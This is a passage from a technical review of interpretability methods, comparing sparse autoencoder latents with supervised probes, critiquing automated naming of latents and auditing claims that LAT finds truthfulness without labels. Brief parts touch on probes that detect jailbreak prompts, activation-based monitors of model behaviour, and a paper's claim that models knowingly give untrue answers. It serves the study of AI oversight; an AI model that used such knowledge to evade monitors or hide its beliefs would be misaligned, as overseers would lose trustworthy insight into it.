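Lee tested a linear probe much more strictly than the latents. The probe, fitted with labels to separate coherent prompts from the rest, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Lee kept all versions of each case together, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a case it had trained on. Lee also shuffled the labels 1,999 times and corrected for trying 35 depths, which gave a P value of 0.018. The evidence for the supervised probe is therefore stronger than the evidence for the latents, even though the dictionary was trained without labels.

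### Giving other methods the same labels

A researcher who has labels to pick a latent could also use them to fit a probe, so it is worth knowing which works better. Shi and colleagues compared tuned parsers with supervised ones for the same reason.

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they used labels to select 16 or 128 latents and fitted a classifier to only those latents. The alternatives were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they chose the method with the best validation score for each task, and tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers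 slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either. Validation scores can't be trusted when training data is mislabelled, so for that case they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

They also used labels for some of the set-up. They chose the layer where the standard methods did best, which may favour those methods, and narrowed down the SAEs by average test score, which may favour SAEs. Neither choice seems likely to explain such consistent results over so many tasks.

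One earlier comparison was more favorable to SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how the choice of comparison method can make SAEs look better. Their SAE classifiers normally use only the last token, and beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. On 60 of the tasks, they let the SAE classifiers use each latent's maximum over the whole text, and the share rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the standard methods a way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they repeatedly believed promising SAE results at first, only to see them disappear once they found a strong alternative.

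*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which should have helped the SAEs. Each concept had 144 labelled training texts and about 72 others for testing detection. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that react to the word alone. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and the overall score combined the three ratings.

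| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent picked with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent picked by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

For detection, using labels to pick the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so more than half of the labelled pick's advantage over chance (0.222 of 0.417) came from the labels. Wu and colleagues scored the latents on different texts from those used to pick them, so the gain can't be explained by picking a noise latent that scored well by luck. The dictionaries did contain good detectors, but finding them took labels. Even the latents picked with labels did no better than a classifier that counts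 words.

Using labels to pick latents didn't help with steering. The latents that best detected a concept were slightly worse at producing it than the ones picked by description, so a latent selected for detection may not steer well.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more practical task, recognising users who ask for something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that weren't in the training set. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training set. About 20 latents together did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

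They had expected the opposite, since a probe using a few clean concepts should be less likely than a dense probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed the concepts needed to detect it. The SAE certainly lost some information, because probes fitted to its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes fitted to the original activations. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

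Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply to the AxBench result in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that SAEs steer much better if someone picks the right latents. They use labels to pick them. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire on posts with a given tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA figure, although prompting still did better.

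They tuned these rules on one layer and seven forums and held out another layer and four other forums, so the result isn't just a product of tuning. But they compare the 50 best matches in a large dictionary with a LoRA score averaged over other concepts, which nobody had selected for being easy. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests that some of them were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, which easier topics alone wouldn't explain. The reply makes a good case that SAEs contain useful steering latents, but not that one can find them without labels.

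### Looking for something nobody specified

Unsurprisingly, a method fitted to find a concept beats one that wasn't. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the negative results come from tasks of this kind, where the researcher specifies the concept in advance. They think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know attracts clicks.

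For headlines, researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe what each one responds to. Each description is a hypothesis, which people or another model can test by marking headlines for the concept directly and checking whether it predicts clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so a latent that misses half the relevant headlines does little harm here, though the same fault would be serious in a detector.

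This is a strong argument for a particular use of SAEs, but the researcher still needs held-out data, because they have used click counts as labels to search thousands of latents. If a latent correlates with clicks by luck in one set of headlines, marking the same headlines for its concept may reproduce that correlation, so the check has to use new headlines.

Peng and colleagues give several examples of concepts that researchers hadn't specified. In one, a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Many other latents were presumably active then too, and the researchers picked the ones that explained the rhyme. They then confirmed the explanation by intervening on the model. In another example, researchers applied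 SAEs to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that the raters often favoured toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

Some of the clearest discoveries have been faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before fitting their final probes, so SAEs were partly responsible for the linear probe's excellent performance. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar case, in which a classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as italic headers, as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

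Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Held-out texts from the same dataset wouldn't have exposed this, because they have the same fault. Another latent, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the disputed sentences looked ungrammatical to the researchers too. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 as wrong, though native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%.

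On the examples where the vote contradicted the labels, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression trained on those labels. This may be because the labels were used only to pick the latent, so the method could not memorise thousands of wrong labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues could have made both discoveries without an SAE. Logistic regression flagged many of the same CoLA sentences, and the classifier for machine-written text responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. Smith and colleagues accept that this method might have worked for them, but doubt that they would have thought to look. SAEs have a practical advantage because a researcher can read through a list of separate latents, while a probe gives one direction that mixes everything together.

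In these dataset cases, the researchers used labels to help choose which latents to inspect. They ranked latents by how well each separated two classes, and the top-ranked ones surprised them. They didn't need to claim they had used no labels, because anyone can confirm, without looking at a latent, that a dataset lacks question marks.

### What a reader needs to know

To judge whether a latent is a discovery, a reader needs to know how many latents the researcher searched and how many fired on her texts. Lee's latent 753 shows why both numbers matter. The reader also needs to know what rule the researcher used to pick latents, including any labels it relied on, and whether she chose it before seeing the results. If she looked for twenty concepts and found three, the report should include the seventeen failures.

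Discarded latents matter most when someone picks features by eye. Suppose a researcher inspects the 50 latents most active on prompts about deception and reports only the four that seem to fit. The other 46 might respond to punctuation, fiction or quarrels. If many respond to quarrels, the four may be responding to conflict rather than deception, and a reader who sees only those four can't tell. Reporting a random sample of the 46 would be enough to alert readers to this possibility.

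A useful report might state that 2,100 of 16,384 latents fired on 200 labelled texts, and that the researcher ranked those latents by AUROC, inspected the top 50 and discarded 46 for listed reasons. It would give the AUROC of the remaining four on new texts and the best score from the same search with shuffled labels. New texts from a different source are better still. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' latents detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

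## Naming what a dictionary feature represents

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To call latent 753 a paradox latent, somebody has to look at the texts that activate it and describe what they have in common. That description is a label, whoever writes it. A wrong label doesn't change the dictionary, but it makes the claim about what the latent represents false.

### From activating texts to a score

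A person can name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a theme. This would take far too long for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model for most of the reading.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure on the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. (A neuron is one of the model's own units and, like a latent, has one activation per token.) They show GPT-4 excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 writes a short description, such as "color-related words". GPT-4 then gets the description and some excerpts without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

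OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that they were worse than people's. The descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper version for SAEs. They run the language model on ten million tokens of text and record where each latent activates. For each latent, they give Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a description. They estimate that describing a million latents this way would cost $200.

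Researchers also score descriptions with simpler tests than predicting exact activation strengths. In detection, a model is given the description and a mixture of excerpts and identifies which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, the excerpts have certain tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. A description with the right word but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so it helps to run both.

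### Nineteen texts out of twenty

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 texts out of 100,000. A researcher reads the 20 texts with the strongest activations, finds an apology in 19 of them, and names the latent "apology". But only 300 of the 1,000 activating texts contain an apology. Most of the others contain thanks, excuses or polite refusals, and the latent fires more weakly on them. The collection has 400 texts with apologies, so the latent does not fire on 100 of them.

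Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a name as a prediction that the unit fires on everything the name fits and on nothing else. They measure two kinds of error:

precision = activating texts that fit the name / all texts that fit the name = 300/400 = 75%

recall = activating texts that fit the name / all activating texts = 300/1,000 = 30%

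Precision and recall swap if someone uses the latent to search for apologies. The search would find 75% of them, but only 30% of the texts it flagged would contain one.

The researcher could try the broader name "tactful language". Suppose it fits all the top 20 texts and 900 of the 1,000 activating ones, but also 2,100 texts on which the latent doesn't fire, including the 100 apologies. Its recall would then be 90% and its precision 30%. The table compares the two names, assuming that the scoring model never misapplies them and that each detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts.

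| Measure | "Apology" | "Tactful language" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 20 texts that fit | 95% | 100% |
| Recall | 30% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 30% |
| Detection accuracy, top 20 against random non-activating texts | 97% | 99% |
| Detection accuracy, all activating against random non-activating texts | 65% | 94% |
| Detection accuracy, all activating against tactful non-activating texts | 63% | 45% |

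With only the strongest activations, "apology" and "tactful language" both look like excellent names. Sampling from all the activating texts shows that "apology" has poor recall, but it makes "tactful language" look much better than it is. That name is too broad, which random texts rarely reveal because few of them are tactful. Replacing the random texts with tactful texts on which the latent doesn't fire puts "apology" ahead.

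Detection scores are even more misleading for latents that rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating excerpts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical latent. If a latent fires on one text in 10,000, a name that fits 90% of the activating texts and 2% of the others scores 94% on a balanced detection test, but its precision is below 0.5%.

### High scores and poor predictions

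Names used in practice have similar problems. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons from the top-scoring 0.6% of those that Bills and colleagues had described, all with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each description. To measure recall, they found passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the description. Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

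Names paired with random neurons got almost nothing right, so the names contain information. But a neuron's original score did not predict how well its name did on the new test (correlation −0.1). That correlation is weak evidence, since all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

The original scoring used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is about 50%. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random excerpts reveal the mistake about one time in 200. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score.

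### Names that change with the texts

The researcher also chooses which collection of texts to search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model, and found the ten from each dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have confidently given this neuron a clear name, but the name would have depended on the dataset.

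Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two people annotated each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those made up of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The result for random directions is the biggest problem for treating a clear theme as evidence that a unit is meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Sentences from another dataset occupy a different region, so the topic at the far end of the same direction changes.

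They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell along the neuron in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce. Their study covers only neurons and random directions in one model. SAE latents may well be more consistent, but the same check is easy to run on them.

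The choice of texts also affects which SAE latents can get a name. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their ten million tokens. When they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which excerpts to show the describing model. Using only the strongest activations gave concise, specific names that fitted those excerpts but often missed the rest. Sampling evenly across all strengths sometimes gave names too broad to be useful. Random sampling covered more kinds of excerpt, though it sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. None of these choices is neutral, because a latent that responds strongly to apologies and weakly to other tactful language can reasonably be named for either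 apologies or tactful language.

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can also share something irrelevant. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues studied this in image models in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026). If cats often sit in cartons, a unit that responds to cartons may be named "cat". They pair each strongly activating image with a similar image that activates the unit only weakly, then ask a vision-language model what the first group has that the second lacks. For 200 SAE latents with three proposed names each, this raised the number of different names from 390 to 529. The names also predicted activations better for all but one of the models used to write them, and the largest improvement was over 18%.

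Several methods labeled one latent "spider" or "garden spider". The full method, which also subtracts what the two groups of images share, produced "spider web". This is probably right, because one of the images that activated the latent most strongly showed a web with no spider. But subtracting too much can make the labels worse. For a latent that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat, and the method produced "elephant tree", which is a plant. On images of skin lesions, where the two groups looked almost identical, full-strength subtraction ranked last of five methods when the options were limited to the standard labels.

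The contrast also adds a judgement, because someone has to define what counts as similar. Bouanani and colleagues use CLIP, an image-and-text model, to measure similarity. If CLIP doesn't represent the feature that matters, the contrasting images won't isolate it.

### The describer's own words

A describer can only use concepts it has words for, and it tends to find one whether or not it fits. In the BERT study, one annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56, although they annotated different sets. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues examined contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to refute. Other wording is also ambiguous. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only toppings, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire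 on a question mark. The scoring model has to decide what the description covers, and if it decides generously, a vague name gets a good score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. One latent activated most strongly on text about a concert in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. It was evidently detecting the token "Stark", but its machine-written name was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this name might conclude that the network had a concept of authority, even though it had learned nothing.

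### How steady the scores are

Researchers often count a name as successful if its score passes a threshold, so it matters whether a latent would get the same score twice. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. Reliability is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if a latent's repeated scores differ as much as the scores of different latents, though estimates can fall slightly below zero. "Simulation" refers to the method of Bills and colleagues.

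| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random sample of excerpts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, but drawing new excerpts from the same collection changed the ranking of latents almost completely. The ten latents with the highest-scoring descriptions in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. SAE architecture explained far less of the variation in scores than these evaluation choices did, which is a problem for papers that use such scores to argue for a new architecture.

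Low reliability across collections is sometimes expected, since a latent for program code should score differently on novels. This doesn't justify low reliability across new samples from one collection, though each collection had only 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens. Many latents may therefore have had few activating excerpts, and larger collections would probably give steadier scores. Average scores were also much steadier than individual ones. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. Readers can therefore put some trust in an average over hundreds of latents, but very little in a single latent's score of 0.9 from one run.

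### Good names for random networks

If names show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should get worse names. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised versions of each. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. The scores for trained and randomised models were similar in many settings, particularly in larger models.

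A random network still gives the token "Stark" the same starting vector every time, and much of that regularity persists through the later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "Stark", and a describer can often describe it usefully. A control condition removed this regularity by giving every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that was not reflected in the scores. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents that responded to many different tokens still had accurate names. In randomised models, such latents generally had poor names. The result shows that a good average score could come from thousands of latents for single words, and that a claim about abstract concepts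 needs evidence about abstract latents in particular. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. In their "soft-frozen" SAE, each latent's dictionary direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, using up to 15 top texts per latent. A second copy then used each description to try to sort 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 others. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

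This baseline is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move each direction much closer to a useful one than chance would. The encoder was also trained without constraint, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what these names describe.

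A stricter baseline fixes the encoder's directions at random and lets the SAE learn only the thresholds and the dictionary. Roughly 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. This agrees with the BERT result that random directions often have a recognisable theme, but a large gap remains between random and trained latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgement on SAEs, which seems right.

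### A second training, a different list of names

Even an accurately named latent may not appear in another training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired latents one to one across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and dictionary directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

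Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the share fell to 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of SAE, which uses the sparsity penalty described earlier, was more consistent than the newer type, which keeps only the k largest latents.

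Shared latents had better names on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal writing, and its name scored 0.91 at detection. The closest latent in the second SAE matched it poorly (cosine 0.27) and had a vague name that scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples to show this contrast, so these examples aren't typical.

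Two dictionaries can divide up the same activations differently, as in the French contract example, so a latent found in only one of them isn't necessarily an error. But if a latent appears in one run and not the next, its name alone can't support a claim that the model uses that concept as a unit. A missing latent is equally weak evidence that the model doesn't, since another seed might have produced it.

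### Translating activations directly into text

Some newer methods skip the list of activating texts and translate an activation directly into words. The simplest needs no extra training. In a version described by Paulo and colleagues, the researcher asks the model what a placeholder word means and inserts the latent's direction into the model's activations at that word. The model's continuation serves as the description.

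Other methods train a decoder, a language model that takes activations as input. An activation oracle learns to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder combines a model that writes a description of an activation with a second model trained to rebuild the activation from the description.

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. If people or another model supplied the answers, the oracle is a probe fitted with labels, and errors in those labels can carry over to its answers about new activations. If the answers come from the source text itself, such as which words came next, nobody has to annotate anything, but somebody still chose the questions. An autoencoder can learn from reconstruction alone, without a set of correct descriptions. But the language model that writes its descriptions learned from human text, so it starts with human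 concepts and human expectations about what a model might be thinking.

A fluent decoder may also draw its answer from its own training instead of the activation. Davies and Khakzar point out that a language model trained to caption images from a fixed image encoder is in effect an extremely expressive probe, so its success may reflect what the language model learned rather than what the encoder represents. For example, a decoder might describe the activation at the end of "The capital of Australia is" as representing Canberra. But the activation might contain only "capital" and "Australia", and the decoder could have supplied the city from its training.

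One check is to train the model under study to represent Sydney as Australia's capital, while leaving the decoder unchanged. If the decoder still outputs "Canberra", the answer came from the decoder. With an autoencoder, one can also change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the description. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, its good score was not evidence for the word "Canberra". A third check is to give the decoder only the source text, without the activation. If its output is just as accurate, the activation may have contributed nothing.

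In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it in production, but that the method isn't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches bad behaviour can be useful even if some of the information in its output comes from the decoder, but its usefulness doesn't show that it has read the model's own beliefs.

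### Treating a name as a hypothesis

A researcher who treats names as hypotheses can accept nearly all of these results. If somebody tests the name, it doesn't matter that a describer guessed it from 20 texts or that the describer's vocabulary came from people. A name doesn't have to be unsupervised to be right. But each kind of test supports a different conclusion.

If a name predicts a latent's activations on new texts, that supports the claim that the latent fires on what the name describes. The texts should cover weak activations as well as strong ones and come from more than one source. The researcher should report precision at the latent's actual firing rate as well as accuracy on a balanced set. If she kept the best-scoring of several descriptions, she needs to test it on another set of new texts, for the same reason as with layers.

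Contrasting texts test whether the name is too broad or refers to something that only accompanies what makes the latent fire. For the apology latent, these would include polite refusals without an apology and apologies on which the latent doesn't fire, both of which are rare in random texts.

Interventions test whether the latent affects what the model does. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match the other prompt. On most tasks, neurons selected using their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Neurons selected because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so those layers did contain neurons that could affect the answers, but the descriptions were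 a poor way to find them.

An intervention can sometimes reveal a better name for a latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it. When they switched it on, the model produced words about reputation. They warn that a strong enough intervention can force almost any output, so comparisons should use interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. A successful intervention doesn't show that the latent is a natural unit of the model. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with random dictionary directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of targeted edits to facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs.

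These tests all depend on which rival names the researcher thinks of. A latent named "true statement" could pass them all and still track popular belief rather than truth, unless the tests include claims that most people are known to get wrong.

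## Auditing a claim that no labels were used

A reader can usually check a claim that no labels were used from a paper's methods section and appendices, without running anything:

1. List every choice that could have changed the direction, its sign or its name, starting with the texts.
2. Write next to each choice what decided it. This could be convention, unlabelled data, the researcher's idea of the concept, labels for easier questions, or labels for the test questions themselves.
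3. Count the options. Choosing one of K options takes at most log₂ K bits of information.
4. Match the choice to a claim. If labels decided it, the no-labels claim is in trouble. If the researcher's idea of the concept decided it, the prominence claim is weaker. If a different feature could have led to the same choice, so is the meaning claim.

The list is the hardest part, because some choices are easy to overlook. *How well do truth probes generalise*, the comparison of about 1,500 probes described earlier, listed LAT and contrast PCA as unsupervised. A reader asked whether labels had set the sign. The author confirmed this and added a footnote, where he or she also disclosed a use the reader hadn't asked about, which was to keep one true answer and one false one for questions that had many. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm's settings would have missed this second use.

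### LAT on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues make a good test case because they make strong claims and describe how they used labels. They used a version of TruthfulQA in which each question has several possible answers, only one of them right. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. For their prompting heuristic, they instead ask the model how truthful each answer is, offer seven verbal ratings, and average the ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. LAT picks the answer that scores highest along the direction it finds.

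The table gives accuracy in per cent for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. The last three rows show results for LAT directions fitted to the three sets of texts described earlier.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Heuristic | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, science exam | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

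Each LAT row also depends on labelled examples, which Zou and colleagues used to choose the sign and the layer. They used 25 further exam questions for the first set, five further model-written examples for the second, and the same six sample questions they had fitted the direction to for the third. They describe similar tests on other benchmarks just before this one, and write there that they "only use labels to identify the layer and direction for reporting the results", where "direction" means the sign. They don't specify in that sentence which labelled examples they used for those benchmarks, and an auditor would want to know whether the examples came from the test data.

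The audit of the TruthfulQA experiment looks like this:

| Choice | What decided it | Options | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template that asks about truthfulness | The researchers' idea of the concept | Unknown | Prominence |
| Texts whose answers vary in truthfulness | The same idea | Three sets, all reported | Prominence |
| Last token | Reasoning about how models predict text, checked on a labelled task | Four positions in an appendix | No labels |
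| Top principal component | A fixed rule | One | None |
| Layer | Labelled examples | 80 in the largest model | No labels, meaning |
| Sign | Labelled examples | Two | No labels, meaning |
| The name "truthfulness" | The template and the test score | Unknown | Meaning |

The procedure therefore used labels to choose the layer and sign, though not in the fit. The accuracy is still a fair estimate because those labels didn't come from the test questions.

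Choosing the token position by test score could have inflated accuracy more. In a separate comparison on the exam questions, the 70B model scored 64.3% with the last token and between 60.4% and 69.5% with the three pieces of the word "truthfulness". On the 13B model, the four positions ranged from 44.1% to 56.8%. But the last token, which Zou and colleagues used for their main results, was the best of the four only on the smallest model, so they would have chosen differently if they had gone by test score.

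A related experiment uses labels less visibly. The paper's introduction describes an 18.1-point gain in TruthfulQA accuracy from making models more honest in a "fully unsupervised manner". According to an appendix, the researchers chose the strength and layers of one such intervention by how probable it made truthful responses on a few self-generated examples. For another, which involves some training, they used a validation set of science questions to decide when to stop training. Both methods are reasonable, but they require knowing which responses are true.

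The template names the concept, so the scores support the prominence claim less than they appear to. Zou and colleagues also report that a small fraction of runs on other benchmarks did much worse than average, which they attribute to samples of texts in which the top component captured some superficial feature. So even with the template, truth isn't always the most prominent difference.

"Representation Engineering" attributes much of the low standard score to the model "knowingly" giving answers that depart from its internal concept of truth, and calls this dishonesty. But on the 70B model, the heuristic, which just asks the model differently, closes 29.3 of the 39.9 points between standard scoring and the best LAT result. Much of the gap may therefore reflect a poor way of reading answers from probabilities. The 7B model supports the paper's view better, since the heuristic barely helps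 there and LAT adds more than 25 points.

The direction could also represent other things. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so a direction that tracked popular belief should do badly on them, which counts in LAT's favour. But a commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise* points to questions such as which of your beliefs people find controversial, where the dataset's preferred answer is "I have no comment." A direction that tracked caution would get that question right, so the score alone can't rule out that LAT found caution.

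### What seven bits can do

The 70B model has 80 layers, and each layer's direction has two signs, so using labels to select a layer and sign means picking one of 160 options. That takes at most log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. In the version with five labelled examples, if each label is either true or false, there are only 32 possible patterns of labels, so they can supply at most five bits.

This gives Zou and colleagues a strong defence. Each activation in this model is a list of 8,192 numbers, so specifying just the sign of each component of a direction would take 8,192 bits. Seven bits can't specify such a vector, so almost everything about it must come from the model's activations on the chosen texts.

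Choosing among only 160 directions is also very unlikely to produce a high score by luck. The chance that at least one of them passes a test is at most 160 times the chance that any given one does, however similar neighbouring layers are. If a direction's answers to 400 yes/no questions were coin tosses, the chance of getting at least 70% right would be about 4 in 10¹⁶. The chance that at least one of 160 such directions did so would still be less than one in a trillion.

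Work on supervised learning supports the idea that unlabelled data can supply most of the structure. In *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) write a model's prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. They choose all the weights without looking at the labels, and add the labels only at the end. Versions of several standard methods built this way performed about as well as the usual ones. However, they still use every training label in that last step, while LAT needs far fewer labels.

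In the post on alignment discussed earlier, Burns expects that picking out a future model's own beliefs from its few truth-like features will take one to three more bits. He thinks that needing even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't make much difference. He also suggests a way to find one of those bits without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should give one much closer to 0% or 100%.

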